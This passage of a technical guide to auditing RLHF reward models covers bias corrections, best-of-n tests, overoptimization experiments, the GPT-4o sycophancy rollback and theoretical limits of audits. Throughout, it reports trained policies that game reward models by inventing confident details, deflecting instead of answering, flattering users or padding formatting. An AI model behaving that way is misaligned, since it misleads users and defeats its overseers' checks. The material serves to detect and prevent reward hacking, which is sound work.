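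The strength of the correction matters even for simpler biases. Fein and colleagues measured how well a reward model's preference for a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label matched whether the answer was correct. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength but fell to 0.01 at 1.5 times full strength. For the Llama version, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength. A team should therefore tune the strength $\alpha$ for each reward model, using pairs it won't use in the final audit.

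The corrections had little effect on accuracy. Combining the length, position and uncertainty corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues confirmed statistically that the loss was below 5 points, a generous margin given that about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. When they used the length correction in best-of-64 selection on maths questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

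### When one bias replaces another

A repair can succeed on the bias it targets and still make the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

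They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each value.

| Measure | No penalty | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

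The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose and its factual accuracy fell. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left stated confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it discouraged expressions of doubt, which add words and which reward models already tend to score low. They call this bias substitution, because optimization moves from one bias to another.

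Substitution is probably only part of the explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15, and shorter answers may have lost accuracy because they left less room to work out the facts. The penalty was also severe: at $\lambda = 8$, an extra 50 tokens lowered an answer's score by 4 points, enough to cancel a preference confidence of 0.98. Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model already penalised long answers to maths questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a poorly fitted correction can do harm, but weaker evidence that a careful one would.

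Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed audit set can't always reveal such harm. In a simplified version of their proof, a reward model's score is the sum of length, confident tone and true quality, and the repair removes length. The average changes in the trained policy are then

$$\Delta_{\text{tone}} = -\frac{\rho_{LT}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta},$$

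where $\rho_{LT}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with tone and with quality in the starting policy's answers. If that policy's longer answers tend to be better, removing the bonus for length lowers quality. If its shorter answers tend to sound more confident, the repair makes the policy sound more confident. The audit pairs reveal neither effect if their correlations differ from the policy's. The same repair with the same audit results can therefore help one policy and harm another.

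This argument is weaker when the audit pairs come from the starting policy, because those pairs contain the relevant correlations, at least until training changes the policy substantially.

A re-test of a published length correction shows this problem in real reward models. The correction estimates how scores change with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the within-prompt correlation was stronger than before. On maths questions, the correction lowered best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points for one model.

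### Running the second audit

Before starting the repair, the team should set aside test perturbations that the repair won't use, along with preference pairs whose prompts don't appear in the repair data. The held-out perturbations should differ in kind from those in training. If the model is trained on keyboard typos, for example, translation or added Markdown would show whether the improvement extends beyond typos. Random letter swaps would be a weak test because they resemble the training data. If the model fails on translated text, the team can train on Spanish and hold out Chinese.

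After the repair, the auditor should rerun the whole audit. Retesting only the failed scenario would have missed the rise in stated confidence after the length penalty. The new audit should include sensitivity tests and changes to only one answer, and check for shifts in both directions, since a repair can turn a bonus for length into a penalty. A best-of-n run on the policy's own prompts can also show whether the answers the repaired model selects have changed in length, stated confidence or sycophancy.

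The report should give accuracy on the original pairs as well as the drop after the changes, because a repaired model can keep more of its advantage over chance and still be less accurate. On Chat Hard, the standard model of Wu and colleagues kept only 20% of its advantage after the changes, and the regularized model kept 47%. On Safety, the standard model kept 73% and the regularized model kept 80%, but the regularized model was less accurate both before and after the changes.

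A repair can also change the scale of the scores. Moving the scores of paraphrases closer together may shrink the gaps between other answers too, so the auditor should recalibrate the repaired model. The team may also need to adjust the drift penalty, because halving every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling $\beta$.

Once a team has trained a reward model on a suite of perturbations, a good result on that suite no longer shows that the model is robust in general. The same applies to failures found by a search, such as those that Pathmanathan and Huang add to the training data in REFORM. Even if the team never trains on a suite, its results become less reliable when the team keeps trying repairs until one passes. If an unsuitable model has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of five independent attempts will pass. The team should therefore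 compare repairs on a development set and use the held-out perturbations once, on the model it has chosen. If that model fails and the team uses the result to guide another repair, the next audit needs new perturbations and new pairs.

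## Checking the audit against trained policies

An audit scores stored answers, but the team needs to know how a policy behaves after learning from the scores. The team can start with best-of-n sampling, because it needs no training, and follow with a short training run if the reward model does well. In both steps, something other than the reward model has to judge the answers.

### Best-of-n sampling first

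The team draws a large set of answers to each prompt once, scores them with the reward model and has an independent judge rate them. It can then work out the result for every smaller n without drawing again. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, sort the $N$ answers to a prompt from the lowest reward score to the highest. If one draws $n$ of them at random and keeps the top scorer, the chance of keeping the answer in position $i$ is

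$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

Suppose the judge rates four answers 3, 5, 6 and 4, listed from lowest to highest reward score. A single random answer averages 4.5. Best-of-2 averages 4.83, best-of-3 averages 4.5, and best-of-4 always picks the last answer, which is rated 4. The average reward score rises with n, but the average rating peaks at n = 2.

Reward models' own scores can't show which of them selects the best answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models that chose among up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but a separate reward model used as a proxy for human judgement rated those answers lowest.

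The auditor can also use the same set of answers to test the audit, scoring them once with the original prompt and once with typos added to the prompt. If the loss of confidence under typos matters in practice, the answers that score highest with the typos will be worse than those that score highest without them.

A training run is still necessary after a good best-of-n result, because best-of-n can only choose among answers that the starting policy already writes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, true quality did not decline at any n up to 256, which corresponds to a drift of about 4.5, but their trained policies ended with a drift of between 112 and 261. One of those policies had learned to earn extra reward through formatting, which best-of-n had not revealed.

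### Overoptimization and equally accurate reward models

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* made the study of overoptimization systematic. Early in training, a rising reward usually reflects better answers, but later the policy increasingly produces answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers have since tried to find out what the policy learns when this happens.

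Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama policies on two reward models, one built from each model family. The Qwen reward model was more accurate when both had equal data, so they trained it on 3,000 preference pairs instead of 20,000. Both reward models then ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They used the average score of two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. They trained each combination of policy and reward model three times, with 600 steps per run.

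To measure overoptimization, the researchers rescaled all scores to a common unit and calculated a capture index:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in true quality}}{\text{gain in reward}}.$$

If the reward rises by 2.0 and true quality by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the reward gain is not matched by a gain in true quality. The table shows the index at the end of training, along with the policies' behaviour on two sets of about 300 questions. One set contains ordinary factual questions, and the other contains questions about laws, novels, companies and other things that don't exist.

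| Policy | Reward model | Gain without true quality | Answered correctly | Left unanswered | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

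The two reward models had the same accuracy but produced policies with opposite faults. The Qwen model rewarded confident details, so its policies invented them. The Llama model rewarded responses that appeared diligent, so its policies tended to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. A team that tested only for invented details would have considered the Llama reward model a great success because its policies fabricated much less, even though they had mostly stopped answering.

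A perturbation audit could have caught the first vice, inventing details. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen reward model already scored invented details about half a standard deviation or more above honest uncertainty. An auditor who changed one answer in a pair from "I can't find this law" to a made-up summary would have seen the score rise. The second vice, deflection, was harder to foresee. On the starting Qwen policy's answers, the Llama reward model scored invention and honest uncertainty about equally, and it scored deflection higher only in the answers that policy wrote after training.

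Neither reward model's scores changed when an answer gave in to a user's wrong suggestion. This kind of sycophancy stayed at about its original level in the trained policies, probably because increasing it earned no extra reward. Fixing a reward model that rewards a fault is therefore more urgent than fixing one that fails to penalize it, although failing to penalize the fault leaves it in place.

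When judging how much of the 41% to 66% comes from exploiting systematic faults, a baseline of roughly 30% is better than zero. Part of any gain is unreal even if the errors are purely random, as in Wen and colleagues' model of noisy scores. Each reward model's scores had a correlation of about 0.71 with true quality, so noise alone would give a capture index of about 0.29 if both were on the same scale. Best-of-n selection at a drift of 4 gave between 0.24 and 0.37, close to this prediction.

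The average policy's true quality levelled off and did not decline overall. Judges preferred the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model to its starting version about 67% of the time. The drift penalty may explain the plateau, since an exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a small decline. The policies and reward models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

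"True quality" was itself measured by a pair of reward models. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is the model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. Two language-model judges from an unrelated family agreed with the pair's combined verdict on about 86% of comparisons, which is reassuring for ordinary text but doesn't rule out shared biases.

### Setting up a short training run

A pilot run should use the policy the team intends to train, or a smaller one from the same family. Ma and colleagues used a tiny policy so that improvements would come from the reward model rather than the policy's ability. That makes reward models easier to compare, but a weak policy may miss exploits that a stronger one would find. Malik and colleagues' PPO results showed that the match between policy and reward model also matters.

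A pilot can easily be too short. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the capture index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600, and true quality peaked at step 370. A team that stopped after 50 steps would have seen almost nothing wrong. A full run took between 7.4 and 8.8 hours on four GPUs. If that is too much compute, a shorter run with a weaker drift penalty may expose faults sooner, though it will exaggerate how much those faults matter under the intended penalty.

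To test the audit as well as the reward model, the team can train one policy on clean prompts and another on prompts with the perturbations that worried the auditor. An independent judge should then compare both policies with the starting policy and with each other, on prompts not used to train either one.

The judge could be a panel of people, a program that checks answers, or a language model from a different family. It shouldn't be the reward model under test or a close relative trained on the same preference data. A language-model judge needs to see each pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues' two main judges picked the same position both times in 15% and 17% of pairs, so in those pairs the order of the answers, not their content, decided the verdict.

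The number of test prompts matters too. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes nearly 800 prompts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500 samples.

### What to log and when to stop

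Wang and colleagues had their policies answer the same 500 held-out prompts every 10 steps. They chose this interval after the drift in a pilot had already passed 4 before the first check.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Reward score and independent quality rating on the same answers | Shows whether the two are separating |
| Drift from the starting policy | Makes runs of different speeds comparable |
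| Each reward signal separately, if there are several | Shows which signal is driving a change |
| Length, formatting and share of questions left unanswered | Reveals changes that an average rating can hide |
| Answers to fixed probes for invention, sycophancy and the audit's failed scenarios | Tests known weaknesses that ordinary prompts rarely expose |
| Saved copies of the policy | Lets the team find out when a fault appeared |

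Wang and colleagues kept only the final version of each policy, so their probes can't show when the policies stopped answering factual questions.

The clearest reason to stop training is that the reward is rising while an independent rating falls. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. His rewards came from programs rather than a learned reward model, so even program-checked rewards need a separate evaluation.

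A flat quality rating is also a warning if the reward keeps rising. Suppose the reward and true quality both rise by 1.0, and then the reward rises by another 1.0 while quality stays the same. The capture index is 0.5 for the whole run but 1 for the latest stretch. The team should calculate both, but only once the reward has risen enough for the ratio to be stable. Wang and colleagues required a gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations.

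A single bad check isn't enough evidence of a decline, because the highest of many noisy ratings tends to be a lucky one. In simulations with no real decline, the end of a run still appeared 0.09 standard deviations worse than its raw peak on average. Averaging neighbouring checks reduced this gap to 0.02. A reasonable rule is to stop training when the smoothed rating falls by more than a limit set in advance. The team should also stop at once if a probe shows a change it would never accept, such as the policy leaving most factual questions unanswered.

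After stopping, penalising the most visible symptom can make the policy worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a length penalty lowered the win rate over the starting policy from 67% to 60%. Replacing the reward with the quality rating for a random 20% of training answers, and adding a small penalty for overrated ones, raised the win rate to 71%. A rating used in training is no longer an independent check, so they used other judges to compare the results.

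### Reward Auditor's policy experiment

Zang and colleagues tested whether their audit could predict the outcome of training. They chose five reward models with low suitability risk and five with high risk, based on the RM-Bench chat audit. They used each reward model to train two policies with PPO, both starting from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B.

The clean policy was trained on unaltered prompts. The other was trained on prompts with typing errors, links and similar noise, and extra instructions steered it towards answers with the style changes used in the audit. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. It was told to judge logic, accuracy and depth, and to ignore style, formatting, language and length.

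Perturbed policies lost to their clean counterparts more often when the reward model was riskier, with a rank correlation of −0.881 between risk and win rate. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.97 to −0.56, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment supports a narrower claim than the size of the correlation suggests.

Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to get. If every low-risk model beat every high-risk one but the order within each group were random, the expected correlation would still be −0.76, and a result as strong as the observed one would occur about one time in ten. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the audit can tell very robust reward models from very fragile ones, but weak evidence that it can rank two similar candidates.

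If the ten models were the five safest and five riskiest of the 26 audited, a correction that assumes normal distributions weakens the correlation to about −0.78. This is still strong, so the choice of extremes would account for only part of the correlation.

Choosing very similar models lowers the correlation instead. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of generative reward models had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained on them. But those accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with performance. Neither this figure nor the earlier one is a general measure of how well a test predicts training.

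Another limitation is that the training prompts came from the same RM-Bench chat questions as the audit, with the same kinds of perturbation. The result shows that a reward model's weakness on these questions affects a policy trained on them, but not that the audit predicts results on new prompts or under other kinds of perturbation.

Zang and colleagues' training runs seem to have been very short. The chat subset has 129 prompts, so one pass with 16 answers per prompt gives the clean policy about 2,000 scored answers, compared with about 307,000 in Wang and colleagues' runs. Slow overoptimization of the kind Wang and colleagues found would hardly have had time to appear. Zang and colleagues also don't say which dataset the 100 test prompts came from. If it was the chat subset, either most of the test prompts were also used for training or the training set was tiny.

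Zang and colleagues used the experiment's results to set their margin, so the experiment did not test the pass-or-fail rule. The rank correlation is unaffected because it needs no margin. A proper test would set the margin in advance and then check whether policies trained with reward models that passed were better than those trained with reward models that failed.

The most serious weakness for a team choosing a reward model is that each perturbed policy is compared with its clean twin. Suppose reward model A improves a policy by 10 points on some quality scale in clean training and by 7 in perturbed training, while reward model B improves it by nothing in either. B's two policies are equally good, so its perturbed policy wins about half the time. A's perturbed policy loses more often than it wins, even though it is 7 points better than B's. By this measure, a reward model that doesn't improve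 the policy at all looks more suitable than a good one with a moderate weakness.

Comparing all 20 policies with the common starting policy would solve this problem without further training. A stronger replication would also include reward models from the middle of the range, use prompts from outside RM-Bench, and repeat each training run with several random seeds. It should report the reward models' original accuracy too, so readers can see whether the audit predicts anything accuracy doesn't.

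### The trickle-down study

In an earlier test, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the meaning of the prompt. For *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, they paired similar questions that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. A consistent reward model should score each answer higher with its own question. Standard reward models chose the right answer for a question 53.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while people did so 82.8% of the time.

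The researchers then trained two policies on questions from the Stack Exchange websites. One used a standard reward model, and the other used a reward model trained further on contrasting pairs like these. Human raters preferred the second policy's answers in 42.2% of comparisons and the first policy's in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest.

Usefulness ratings rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, a statistically significant difference. Ratings of factuality (49.1% and 50.0%) and relevance barely changed. The further training had also left ordinary ranking accuracy almost unchanged, so a standard benchmark would not have shown the improvement.

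It is unclear how many judgements the human comparison included. Shen and colleagues sampled 500 questions, but 31.1% of 500 isn't a whole number. If there were roughly 500 judgements, the preference for the second policy is very unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.004). But 45 judgements, with 19 wins, 14 losses and 12 unsure verdicts, would give the same percentages, and a lead of 19 to 14 could easily be chance.

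The study also compared only two policies. The more consistent reward model had seen extra examples from the same websites that supplied the test questions, so it may have gained from the additional data as well as from better consistency. Because the test changed the meaning of the prompts, it is stronger evidence for including sensitivity tests in an audit than for testing typos or Markdown. Wu and colleagues' repair experiment, with its win rate of up to 59%, is closer to a test of typos or Markdown, but it also relied on a single repaired model that differed from the original in several ways.

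### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

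Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy. It launched the update based on the positive results and later called this a mistake.

The user trial was not fully independent of the training reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the same kind of rating had just become part of the reward. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, that tendency would raise both the reward and the trial result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

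OpenAI doesn't describe any perturbation audit of its reward signals, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have caught the problem. It also published no experiment that isolates the effect of the new signal, and says only that the changes "may have played a part". But auditing each signal separately could easily have missed a fault that depended on the signals' relative weights. A team that combines several rewards should therefore audit the combined score and repeat the pilot run whenever it adds a signal or changes a weight. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

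## What a passed audit does and does not guarantee

Training and selection favour the answers that the reward model scores highest, so a few bad answers with very high scores can ruin a policy while barely changing the result of an audit on a fixed set of pairs.

Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's answers to every prompt are bad, and that the reward model scores these above all the good ones. An audit of 129 independent answers has a 27% chance ($0.99^{129}$) of including no bad ones. Best-of-100 sampling picks a bad answer if any of the 100 candidates is bad, which happens 63% of the time ($1-0.99^{100}$).

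### Rare errors in selection and training

This calculation assumes that the audit's answers come from the same policy and that every prompt has the same share of bad answers. If all the bad answers instead belonged to 1% of the prompts, best-of-100 would go wrong only on those prompts. An audit with one answer per prompt would still miss them 27% of the time.

An audit may miss the problem even if it includes a bad answer. One pair in 129 can change the average confidence by less than 0.01. If the reward model prefers the bad answer before and after a perturbation, that pair may show no drop. The auditor has to read the highest-scoring answers to find the error.

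If people read 129 answers and find no such error, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad answers is 2.3%. At that rate, best-of-100 would pick a bad answer 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that it does so on at most 1% of prompts, the auditor would need to read about 30,000 answers without finding an error, which would take about 500 hours at a minute per answer. Weaker selection requires far fewer answers. With 400 error-free answers, the upper bound is 0.75%, and best-of-4 would pick a bad answer at most 3% of the time.

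Sampling leaves the policy's share of bad answers at 1%, but training can raise it. If bad answers score $d$ points higher than good ones, the ideal solution of the training objective multiplies their odds by $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a lead of 0.23 points makes half of the policy's answers bad, and a lead of 0.5 points makes 99.6% of them bad. Even if bad answers start at one in a million, far too rare for an audit to sample, a lead of 0.69 points brings them to half.

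Actual training may never reach that solution, because a policy learns little from answers it hardly ever writes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a version of this for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact updates. They compare training on the true reward with training on a reward model that is wrong only about a rare set of answers. The two policies stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to training time $T$ if the starting probability of those answers is at most

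$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the reward, and $B$ is the length of the longest vector that represents an answer. If $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about one in a million at $T=1$ and one in 24 billion at $T=2$. The theorem therefore supports ignoring very rare errors in short runs, but not errors in 1% of answers. Its unit of time also doesn't convert into a number of training steps.

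### Why a low average error isn't enough

Suppose 99% of answers are good, with a true quality of about 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true quality of 0 but get a score of 1. The average squared error is 0.01. If the reward model misranks only the pairs with one good and one bad answer, its ranking accuracy on random pairs is 98%. Yet the policy that maximises its score produces only bad answers. With best-of-n sampling, average true quality falls from 0.89 with one answer to 0.81 with 10, 0.33 with 100 and less than 0.01 with 500.

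Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that this problem is general. They measure the reward model's average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the starting policy's answers, and ask how far short of a better target policy $\pi^*$ a method can fall. The answer depends on coverage,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

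which is large when the target policy relies on answers that the starting policy rarely writes. For any method that works from the reward model and the starting policy, there are cases in which the loss of true quality is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. If the target policy writes only the best 1% of the starting policy's answers, in the same proportions, $C$ is 100. With $\varepsilon^2$ at 0.01, the loss can then be at least 0.25, although the typical error is only 0.1.

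For best-of-n, one part of their upper bound on the loss shrinks as n grows, because good answers become more likely to appear. Another part grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, because bad answers with high scores also become more likely. They prove that in some cases the loss itself grows at about this rate. The best n depends on quantities that vary from prompt to prompt and that the team doesn't know.

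These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may do much better. But an audit that reports only an average error or drop can't rule them out.

### What the drift penalty can and can't fix

Under the usual drift penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. Huang and colleagues note that the resulting policy can fall short of the best achievable guarantee whatever value of $\beta$ a team chooses. They recommend a penalty on the squared relative change in each answer's probability, which makes the growth linear:

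$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose good answers score 0.5, the 1% of answers that are bad score 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The share of bad answers can then rise to 99.6% under the usual penalty, but only to 10.9% under the squared penalty.

The comparison makes the squared penalty look better than it should, because the same $\beta$ doesn't make both penalties equally strict. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 would give the usual penalty almost the same result here. But the squared penalty puts a much lower limit on how much more probable an answer can become. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.05, that limit is 21 times the answer's original probability. The limit also holds back rare answers that really are better.

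How well the usual penalty works also depends on how extreme the reward model's errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift and no gain in true quality. For example, if one answer in a million gets an undeserved 1,000 points, a policy that writes such answers 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average, with a drift of only about 0.08. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.004 points.

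They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit. Scores that two older open reward models gave to sampled text looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Using its best result in 1% of answers would have caused a drift of about 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points.

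The positive result is hard to apply to a real reward model, since Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. For instance, a bonus for confident invention goes specifically to wrong answers. A team can prevent extreme rewards by capping the scores, but this wouldn't help in the earlier example, where no score exceeds 1.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

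A reward model can also pass every test of its judgement and still improve a policy very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's answers to the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

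Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy answers the egg question with six minutes half the time and fifteen minutes the other half. One reward model scores these answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are perfectly accurate, but the variances of their scores are 0.25 and 0.000025. In a simple model of training without a drift penalty, training with the second takes 100 times as long to produce the same policy.

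Under their first theorem, the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's own score. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate one gives a very high score to a good answer.

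A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. Suppose one reward model gives 1 point to correct English answers and 0 to everything else, and another does the same for correct Spanish answers. If half of a policy's answers are correct English and one in a thousand is correct Spanish, the variances of the two rewards are 0.25 and 0.001. The first reward model is better for training this policy, and the second would be better for a policy that writes mostly Spanish. Both use the same scale, so rescaling their scores wouldn't remove the difference.

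Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models and built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. After rescaling, the sixth had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The other five had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly, but they improved the policy significantly faster.

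After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one designed to be slow. High variance also didn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

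An auditor can estimate the variance with little compute by scoring about ten answers to each training prompt, after rescaling the reward models' scores to a common range. The variance matters for training but not for best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

The policy also determines which errors do harm. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, a wrong score usually does little damage if it is below the policy's average score, because training generally makes answers with below-average scores less common. A bad answer with a middling score can do more damage if the policy produces it more often than the best answer, because training may first concentrate the policy on the bad answer and then take a long time to move it away.

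One version of ranking accuracy ignores mistakes when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did. But all the correlations in the main experiment were below 0.4 and some were negative, so a team can't rely on this measure to predict its policy's quality.

### What a formal guarantee covers

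*Advantage sign robustness* is a recent example of a formal guarantee for reward models. In many training algorithms, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward model would have to change to reverse an advantage's sign.

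They assume that the scoring layer takes a weighted sum $w\cdot h$ of the answer's internal representation $h$. If the weights change by $\delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta\cdot(h-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The smallest change that can bring the advantage $A$ to zero therefore has length

$$\text{radius} = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}.$$

If an answer scores 0.6 above its group's average and its representation is 3 units from the group's average representation, the radius is 0.2, so no change to the weights shorter than 0.2 can reverse the sign of the answer's advantage. If the distance is 12 units instead, the radius is only 0.05.

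This guarantee is exact, but it covers only the direction of the update for one answer in one group, against changes to the scoring layer's weights. It doesn't cover typos or translation, which change the representation $h$, or changes to the rest of the reward model. It also doesn't show that the direction is correct. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the radius for changes to all the parameters is no larger than the radius for the scoring layer alone. In their tests, answers with a larger radius tended to keep their sign under changes to the whole model (rank correlation 0.72), but that is an observation and not part of the guarantee.

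The training method SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\text{radius}$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, an answer with a radius of 0.2 keeps half its advantage, and one with a radius of 0.05 has its advantage reversed. The method sets $\epsilon$ from the radii in each batch, so at a setting of 0.4 it reverses the updates for 40% of the answers, however reliable the reward model is.

On a summarisation task, SignCert-PO raised a small Pythia policy's win rate against human-written summaries from 21% with the standard algorithm to 60%. For a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters, it made almost no difference (66% against 67%), while a rival method reached 78%. The researchers measured these win rates with a reward model that they had also used to tune every method. With a very weak drift penalty, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, so the guarantee for individual updates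 didn't protect the policy over a whole run.

### When the labels are wrong

Every result in a perturbation audit depends on the assumption that the preference labels are correct. If labellers preferred flattering answers and the reward model learned to score such answers highly, its confidence could stay high under every perturbation. The model would then pass the audit, and a policy trained with it would learn to flatter.

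Random label errors also make passing easier, because a fall in confidence on a mislabelled pair appears as a rise of the same size. If a share $b$ of the labels is wrong at random, the measured average drop is $1-2b$ times the true one. With 10% of labels wrong, a true drop of 0.06 appears as 0.048, which is below a margin of 0.05. The auditor should have people relabel a random sample of pairs without seeing the original labels, and report how often the new labels differ from the originals.

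### Wording the verdict

Zang and colleagues hope that their framework will help build alignment systems that are "verifiably safe", but their definition of suitability refers only to a reward model, a dataset, a perturbation and a margin, not to a policy. Passing a non-inferiority test supports a claim about the average drop on pairs like those in the audit. Any claim about training needs separate evidence, such as a pilot run, and should go no further than that evidence.

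The following verdict uses invented figures.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Version 2.1, with its input template and scoring code |
| Intended use | PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, with $\beta$ at 0.05 and at most 600 steps |
| Prompts | English chat prompts; a random sample of 400 from the training set |
| Pairs | 400, one per prompt, with answers from the starting policy and unanimous labels from three people |
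| Perturbations | Typos at the rate found in real prompts, stray links, synonyms, and Markdown in one or both answers |
| Margin | An average drop in confidence of 0.05, fixed before scoring |
| Result | 84% ranking accuracy on the original pairs; largest average drop 0.021, with a 95% upper bound of 0.033 |
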